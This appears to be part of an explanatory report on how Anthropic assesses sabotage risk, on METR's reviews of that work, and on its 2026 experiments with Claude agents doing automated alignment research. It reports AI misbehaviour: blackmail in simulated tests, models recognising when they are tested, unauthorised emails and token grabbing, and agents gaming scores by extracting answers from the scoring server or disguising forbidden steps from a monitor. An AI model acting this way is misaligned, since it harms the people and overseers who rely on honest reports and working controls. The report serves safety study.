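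Anthropic supported the claim about goals mainly with an alignment audit it ran before releasing Opus 4. The audit used well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. In extreme simulated situations, Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail, but it nearly always openly described its actions. The auditors found no coherent hidden goal. They made no significant use of interpretability, which one of Grosse's sketches is based on.

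These claims support one another. An audit that finds no dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model can't fool the auditors, and Anthropic thought Opus 4 couldn't fool them partly because it was unreliable at anything complicated. A more capable model could therefore weaken all three claims at once, even if its goals were no worse.

Anthropic accepted this and listed conditions that would put the argument in doubt until it had investigated further. These included an improvement in reasoning equivalent to three months of progress at early-2025 rates, and a new method that more than halved the model's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests. The argument would also be in doubt if a model did nearly all the work in a critical area of safety research and no expert routinely reviewed that work closely enough to spot serious problems. This last condition nearly describes automated alignment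 research, so Anthropic would need a new argument just as it handed over the work.

### Why the arguments would not stay separate

Bowman described Anthropic's original, simpler plan as three largely independent arguments: the model cannot commit catastrophic sabotage, it does not intend to, and the company would stop it if it tried.

If the three arguments were independent and each had a 10% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong together only 0.1% of the time. But if all three assume that the model can't deceive its testers, and there is a 5% chance that it can, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%, which is at least 50 times as high.

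None of the three was good enough by itself. Claude could already carry out simple forms of sabotage if nobody was watching. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out that an unusual context would occasionally make one behave abnormally. No leading company had all the monitoring infrastructure it needed to stop the model, partly because of difficult trade-offs with privacy and response time. The team instead defended a few dozen smaller claims and worked out how they combined for each pathway.

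Most of the work was finding out how Anthropic operated, including who would see it if a model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. The team talked to hundreds of people to find out. They discovered, for example, that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the pathways, a kind of detail that hypothetical safety cases had not turned up.

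The process took about six months. Bowman expected later reports to take less time, but AI may not do much to speed up interviewing staff and arguing about threat models.

### What the reviewers found

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team had access to the same information and wrote a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but endorsed the conclusion.

METR, which has no financial relationship with Anthropic, reviewed an unredacted version of the report and also agreed that the risk was very low. Its final review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic revised the report in response.

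The most useful discovery came when METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that such pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It blamed internal miscommunication, revised the report, and said it had moved away from the practice in newer models. All three of the report's sabotage tests relied on reading the model's reasoning, so without an outside reviewer the report would have overstated the strength of its best evidence.

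METR's main disagreement was about what counts as a complex task. It argued that carrying out a long secret plan is difficult, but not mentioning a bad motive might be easy. A model could learn this habit during reinforcement learning without reasoning about it, and could learn to recognise tests in the same way. METR thought Opus 4 was unlikely to be doing this, partly because its abilities were limited, so this reassurance would also stop applying as models improved.

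METR gave little weight to Anthropic's two exercises with model organisms. Auditors had caught the planted behaviours, but these were broad, common and easy to trigger. Anthropic has since trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, to test whether its audits would catch them. These models are closer to the threat in the report, but Anthropic describes them as overt saboteurs, and a model that hides its sabotage would be a harder test.

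In its outside review, METR interviewed only one employee to check Anthropic's answers, and it could not verify the company's estimates of each model's effective compute.

### Reports that came after the models

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, so people had been using it for five months when the report appeared. The report did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had also released by then. Both had seemed to recognise when they were being tested, and Anthropic called this a warning sign that future models might subvert its methods.

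Anthropic tested Opus 4 before releasing it, but only later made a detailed argument about whether those tests and the safeguards were enough. The delay probably did little harm in this case. With a model capable of serious sabotage, a similar delay would leave the company relying for months on a conclusion that no one had properly checked.

Anthropic shortened the delay to days or weeks for Claude Opus 4.6. It used the model internally, released it in February 2026 and published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model shortly afterwards. METR (2026), a review published on 12 March, agreed with the report's overall conclusion but found some of the supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident in that conclusion if the public had not already been using the model.

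This is a reasonable way to learn about a model that can do only limited damage, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to start using a much more dangerous one. Releasing a model publicly also can't make up for not testing it before internal use, where most of Anthropic's pathways begin.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the February 2026 report

Anthropic decided to write a sabotage report on every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would no longer have to make difficult, subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

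The argument for Opus 4.6 has four main claims. First, models trained by Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to develop coherent dangerous goals. Second, tests found no such goals in Opus 4.6. Third, the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. Fourth, its limited abilities to reason without writing things down and to carry out long plans make ambitious harm very hard while safeguards are in place.

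The claims about hiding and planning rest directly on the model's limited capabilities. The claim about training rests largely on the model's resemblance to Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without seeing signs of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic stressed that it could not use this argument to clear all its future models, because it works only when the previous model was not dramatically less capable. The argument became much weaker in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6.

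Anthropic also cited the difficulty of making model organisms as some evidence that small changes to its normal training would not produce a subtle saboteur. In one project, researchers had to use heavy-handed training to give a model a coherent bad objective, and then intensive adversarial training to stop it from readily confessing. The evidence is modest because most of the experiments used weaker models than Opus 4.6.

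During internal trials, Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and aggressively acquired authentication tokens, according to NDTV. Anthropic attributed this to over-eagerness, which is less worrying than a hidden goal but can still cause harm.

Claude models did some of the checking. To find out whether training might reward power-seeking, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 its full training codebase and had it score each training environment from 0 (no concern) to 100. The grader failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. Anthropic used these scores to support its researchers' intuition, so part of the case for Opus 4.6 depended on trusting Opus 4.5, a small example of bootstrapping. AI tools also flagged possible mistakes in how Anthropic rewarded the model, monitored most internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and reviewed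 code before it entered shared codebases.

In February, Anthropic included its sabotage analysis in *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document covering all its models. The report also rates the risks of automated research and of chemical and biological weapons. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low" because Opus 4.6 could do long software tasks well but was far from able to do all the work that research requires.

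METR was much more critical of this section than of the sabotage analysis. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR (2026) published the review on 8 May. Mythos Preview was already in use by then, but the review did not apply to it.

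Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in a separate *Alignment Risk Update* in April. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that the assessment came too late under Anthropic's own policy, which requires an updated analysis when the company deploys a significantly more capable model.

### The August 2026 report

As of December, Anthropic's latest risk report is the 186-page document it published on 14 August 2026. In it, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

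Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A blog post analyzing the report from a security perspective (ai.rud.is, 2026) identifies the immediate cause as the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. The institute had removed the model's normal safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, and the model carried out sustained, potentially harmful activity. The February argument had depended partly on having seen no significant warning signs in earlier models, but this evaluation by outside testers had now produced one.

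The evidence about automated research had also become weaker. Webull reports that Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk as low but was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements in its models.

The most capable model in the report is Model 2, which Anthropic was using internally and did not plan to release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Including an unreleased model was an improvement on the pilot. But the report covers the situation on 15 July, nine days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 partly fills this gap with a shorter assessment.

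Mowshowitz also lists failures that Anthropic disclosed. The company had run unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had also repeated a problem that METR uncovered the year before, exposing models' written reasoning to grading. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these mistakes, but they show that a sound argument can fail in practice because the company does not follow its own procedures.

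By late 2026, most of what had made the pilot's conclusion easy to accept was no longer true, or was less true:

| Basis of the 2025 conclusion | What Anthropic reported in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4 was unreliable beyond tens of minutes of work | Opus 4.6 did long software tasks to a high standard (February) |
| Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning (December) |
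| People took part in every critical part of safety research | Claude led 26% of research and development, under human supervision (August) |
| Monitoring and tests had found no coherent dangerous goals | Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after real incidents (August) |

Anthropic therefore needs better evidence to reach the same conclusion, and more of it has to come from tests on its newest models, even though none of this shows that a newer model has coherent dangerous goals.

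### The 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic writes these reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it overhauled in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that unilateral commitment.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated AI research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, to assess its models' alignment systematically, and to attempt "moonshot" security projects. Its recommendations for the industry go much further. Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe on their own, and that neither outsiders nor its own employees,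 including the chief executive, could use them to cause one. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet this standard alone.

Anthropic acknowledges part of the timing problem in its recommendations. It writes that once AI can automate research, AI systems may also be producing much of the evidence about their own safety. It therefore recommends setting very high standards of evidence and asking whether AI systems could have manipulated the key results.

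Deciding when AI has reached that point has been difficult. In February, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automated research plausibly caused the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely.

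Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an overall gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two years' progress in one year would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on inputs such as compute.

Anthropic compares the pace of progress with past progress, not with what would happen without AI. Suppose other factors slowed progress from a ninefold gain per year to a threefold gain, and automated research brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9) would now take one year, yet the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The comparison makes sense for detecting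 an explosive feedback loop, but AI could take over a large share of alignment research without crossing the threshold.

Once a model passes the threshold, Anthropic must also get an external review of any risk report that covers it if the public version leaves out important information. Before then, Anthropic needs one only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not asked for one for the August report. An independent check is therefore guaranteed only once automation is well advanced, although METR's experience with the pilot suggests that it is useful much earlier.

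Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would be dangerous anyway. In *The Checklist*, Bowman wanted the board to have the final say on important safety claims.

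### The dispute over pausing

Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment because the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Another is when there is strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

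The promises don't cover the situation that seems most likely, a close race among several companies in which at least one is careless. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its obligation to match the others, and a close race leaves the least time for tests.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In his view, a commitment to pause mattered mainly because it would hold when pausing was difficult, so removing it because of that difficulty also gave people reason to doubt Anthropic's remaining promises.

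On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

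Signatures don't settle whether one company stopping alone would make the world safer, and Anthropic's argument could be right if its rivals would carry on regardless. But the argument is hard to test while the companies are racing, and rivals can make it too. OpenAI's summer pause showed that a leading company could briefly stop some of its training without waiting for the others.

Under its old policy, Anthropic had committed to wait until its safeguards were adequate, so testing could in principle take as long as necessary. Now, in a close race, Anthropic can decide how much time to allow for testing. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Neither deadline requires it to stop using the model in the meantime. If a new model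 arrived every 2.4 months, as in the earlier worked example, two and a half generations could pass between full reports.

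## Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tried to speed up alignment research by having Claude do some of it. In two studies in 2026, teams of Claude agents proposed alignment methods, ran experiments and analysed the results with little human direction. People chose the problems and decided how to score the results.

### The April study

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave Claude the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which OpenAI had studied in its 2023 weak-to-strong experiments. They scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR), from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as training on correct answers).

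The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, small open models with about half a billion and 4 billion parameters. The student was much more capable than the teacher. Each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. OpenAI had got its worst results on a similar task in 2023.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Their best PGR was 0.23.

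They then started nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated workspace, tools for training models, and the code for the researchers' own methods. An agent could send the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score. The agents shared findings on a forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools or considering reweighting the training data.

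After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. But at $150 an hour, the rate human researchers earned in the August study, their time would have cost $16,800 before computing costs, so the agents made much more progress for roughly the same money.

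One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, first looked for a pattern in the student's internal activity that seemed to separate good answers from bad ones. It gave more weight to the teacher's labels where they matched this pattern. It then made small random changes to the student and kept adjusting it in the direction that made its choices more confident and less dependent on which answer came first. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples. The researchers thought people were unlikely to have come up with this method.

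The vague starting points helped a lot. Without them, the agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas, and their PGR was a little under three times the human baseline. A fixed workflow hurt their progress because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before starting a full training run.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers next applied two of the agents' best methods to maths and coding, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding, because it relied on the student's judgements before training, which were much poorer for code.

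The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. They suspect they drew out too little of Sonnet 4's ability, because they had only asked it to choose between two answers without reasoning first.

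The study's only result on a model that Anthropic sells is one failed trial of one method. This is weak evidence that the agents' work can't transfer to large models, but there is also no evidence yet that the work that earned the near-perfect score on small models would help to align a large one.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The agents also found that they could group solutions by the AI model that wrote them, and that some groups contained more correct solutions than others.

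In another trick, the agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 percentage points. Correcting one wrong answer raises the student's accuracy by 0.1 points and its PGR by 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005. So an agent that changes one answer and sees the score go up knows the new answer is right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. They also retrained models with many random settings, kept the luckiest result and built on it.

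The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the cap was very strict, such as 10 over hundreds of hours of research.

Some of the shortcuts would also have passed an ordinary check for overfitting, because on maths and coding they still worked on test questions that the researchers had designed to differ from the training questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

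The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high even without outright cheating. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. The maths and coding results are better evidence that the best method works.

### The August study

Chen and colleagues set agents a broader problem in August and closed several of these loopholes.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten alignment failures, four agents surveyed the published research, and then five others worked in parallel until they stopped making progress, for at most 48 hours. Each of these five read the survey and the other agents' results, chose an idea, and described it in a short paper before getting any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

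Another copy of Opus 4.8 then read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or trained the model to imitate a stronger one. A second monitor checked that the code did what the paper described. If both approved, the agent trained a small open model and submitted it for scoring. Because agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, they could no longer look up the right answers or find them by running code.

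The agents tested about 1,600 methods. The table shows what share of the gap to a perfect score the best method closed for each failure. The researchers also tried a leading method for each failure on a larger model.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Size of larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
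| Deception | Says something it "knows" to be false when pressured | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect its answer | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
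| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

These figures are geometric means, which are lower than ordinary averages when results are uneven. A method that closed 60%, 50% and 6% of the gap on three sycophancy benchmarks would score 26%, although its ordinary average would be 39%.

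The improvements on the benchmarks hidden from the agents carried over to the larger models. The researchers also used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an AI agent puts a model through simulated scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Methods that agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

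Larger teams of 12 agents spent a week on each of two bigger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures at once, even though fixing one can make another worse.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

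The comparison favoured the agents because the people never saw how their ideas scored, so they could not improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. If random noise typically moves a score by about 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods will appear about 8 points better than it is.

Anthropic's summary of the study makes the difference between automated and human researchers look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that automated research closed 85% of the gap on deception and that human researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is an average over six people's ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

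The researchers concluded, more modestly, that agents can find promising methods on a scale people can't match, and that people can then refine them. Model use costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so the agents would be useful even if their ideas were no better than people's.

Human guidance didn't seem to help the agents. In 30 further runs, the researchers gave them a person's idea to start from, and they did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own. But the agents had human help in both cases, because they had all read the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29%, although this was a single run. On a new kind of failure, the agents would have no literature to draw on.

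### Cheating in the August study

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor look for cheating in the agents' records, including their written reasoning. Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed 39 out of 1,601, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as the best.

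The true rate could be higher, since the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention misbehaviour in its reasoning. The agents often stated their intentions. For example, one wrote that it could defend a banned plan if it varied the wording enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

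In both studies, the checks worked on agents that were fairly easy to catch. The agents in the April study had already found loopholes their supervisors had missed.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

The August study also included a small test of bootstrapping. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 was slightly less capable, scoring 156 to Opus 4.8's 158 on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

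Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published training procedures for open models use.

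This is the most relevant result for companies' plans, because the model in training was slightly more capable than the automated researcher and was a version of a real product. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the score on a Petri audit of ten failures, and the researchers measured its success with the same kind of audit. Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many other problems. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

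Anthropic had also already aligned Opus 4.8 by its usual methods, so the researchers could compare the two versions. A company using this method on a new model would have no finished version for comparison.

### Why these tasks were easy to automate

In both studies, the agents tried to improve a numerical score. They could test an idea, get its score within hours and use the result to choose the next idea. Scoring also made the work safer to delegate, because a persuasive but wrong argument would not raise the score.

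Many alignment questions have no such number. One example from Chen and colleagues is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it "knows" even when people can't check the answer. Some failures may also be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark. A failure that rarely appears in today's models could become dangerous in a more capable successor, but the agents can't work on it until someone can measure it.

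Some failures may also be slow to measure. In the August study, five agents could try 150 methods in about two days because each method took half an hour to train. If a failure appeared only when a model worked on its own for days, and each trial took three days, the same five agents would need 150 ÷ 5 × 3 = 90 days to try as many methods. A company could run more agents at once, but they would learn less from one another because fewer results would be available when they chose what to try.

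Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment to keep improving, but possibly more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will work, so that agents can run the most promising ones first. This could save a lot of time on familiar problems, but the predictions would be least reliable for new kinds of failure, because the model would have few past results to learn from.

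### From finding ideas to judging them

Wen and colleagues believe that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can try hundreds of ideas cheaply, it matters less how well researchers guess which will work, but researchers need a score that agents can improve only by solving the real problem.

The two studies support this claim for problems that people have already defined well. The agents did most of the work, while the researchers mainly chose the problem, built the tests and found out how the agents had cheated. The work left to people can still be difficult. Designing an evaluation is conceptual research, which Cotton-Barratt expects to be automated later than experiments.

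AI already does some of this work too. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes Bloom, a tool from December 2025 that automatically generates tests for a behaviour a researcher specifies. Chen and colleagues want a similar tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Someone would still have to discover the failure and decide whether the test captured it.

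Anthropic has proposed a way to extend automated research from tasks with scores to tasks that are hard to check. Agents would first use scored tasks to find better methods of weak-to-strong supervision. If these methods worked across many subjects, Anthropic could use them to train agents on "fuzzier" work, such as planning a research project, with people's imperfect judgements as the weak labels. Ideally, the trained agents would have better judgement than the people who supervised them, and could then evaluate research that has no score.

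It is hard to know whether a method that works on scored tasks will also work on fuzzy ones. Research plans have no answer key, so Anthropic would have to infer that a method works on them from its success on tasks such as maths. That inference is risky, because in the April results the best method's PGR fell by half between maths and coding, even though people can check the answers to both.

Wen and colleagues found the agents' ideas much quicker to understand and verify than to invent, which supports Leike's argument that evaluating research is easier than producing it. But they expect agents rewarded only for results to produce ideas that are harder and harder to verify, which they call "alien science". They suggest training agents to explain their work clearly. That might help people follow a good idea, but serious errors could still go unnoticed in research that is hard to check.

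### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Outside these experiments, Claude already does much of Anthropic's everyday research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

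To measure this, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, which had divided the research done at an AI company into more than sixty tasks. Epoch rated each one from 0 to 5 by how far it thought current AI could automate the task. Anthropic had its own models rate how much of the work Claude was doing.

The figure is useful for tracking change, but it doesn't precisely measure how much research AI produces. The ratings came from the same family of models whose work was being rated. A task counts only once Claude is leading it, so the total could jump when several tasks reach that point together, even if Claude is improving steadily. The 26% covers all AI research and development, so Claude's share of alignment research could be higher or lower.

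Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

METR has already done one such assessment, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff from mid-August to late October. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI caused much of the speedup.

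This estimate is more independent than Anthropic's, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, reasoning that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

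If the estimate is right, it is worrying for alignment, because faster progress on well-specified tasks would tend to help capabilities research more than alignment research. Anthropic says that alignment research often involves fuzzier problems.

Claude may be getting better at the less well-specified parts too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a test based on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session as well, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

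Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when researchers went wrong. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better than that choice only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows improvement between models, but not that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

### Anthropic on recursive self-improvement

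Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. In June it said this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. It described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, which it considered most likely based on its evidence, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their successors themselves.

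Anthropic was least certain about what would happen to alignment in that last future. Well-aligned models might find solutions that people had missed, or stop development if they found none. But the occasional misalignment in today's models could get worse as each model builds the next, while people understand it less and less. Anthropic added that people might be unable to build the tools needed to tell which was happening.

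Anthropic therefore argues for automating alignment research, because safety research will fall behind unless it speeds up as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. When Anthropic published the August results, it said that it might eventually want Claude to align its stronger successors directly, once Claude was better at alignment research than the best human researchers.

The argument is convincing if the pace of capabilities research is outside Anthropic's control, but Anthropic helps set that pace and could also give safety research more time by slowing down. It said in June that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a pause by one company would achieve much less. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. METR was then partway through the assessment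 that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since discussed how companies might slow down together. In November Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that because of the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

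Limits like these would address the timing problem directly, because companies would have to run tests before making their models more capable. But Kaplan also sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. For example, loss does not reflect what a model learns during reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much better at research.

### What Anthropic has automated so far

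The two studies automated different tests, and people or other AI systems checked the results:

| Question | Models tested | Who checked the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a student learn to outperform its weak teacher? | Small open models, plus one trial on Claude Sonnet 4 | Researchers, who found and disqualified the cheating |
| Does a method reduce a known failure? | Open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters | Opus 4.8 monitors and a separate evaluator, using tests that people had approved |
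| Can a weaker Claude align a slightly stronger one? | An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Automated Petri audits, including checks for side effects |

Researchers have therefore begun testing automated alignment research on known, measurable failures before AI can do all of AI research. This order leaves the most time, which agents can already use to look for better fixes. However, most of the models the agents worked on were much weaker than the agents, and the researchers had no reason to think that any of these models was trying to deceive its testers.

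The agents' speed may not be the main limit when the model is new and more capable. Sonnet 5's 60 hours would take only about 3% of the 2.4 months between models in the earlier worked example. Finding out whether the new model fails in ways that existing tests don't measure might take most of the remaining time, and the agents in these studies were not asked to do that.

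## Google DeepMind's plan for safety measures that can be used at any time

Google DeepMind, Google's AI company, thinks AI able to match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks could plausibly arrive by 2030. It therefore wants safety measures that it can put in place quickly whenever they are needed. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this an "anytime" approach. Google (2025) announced the paper on 3 April 2025.

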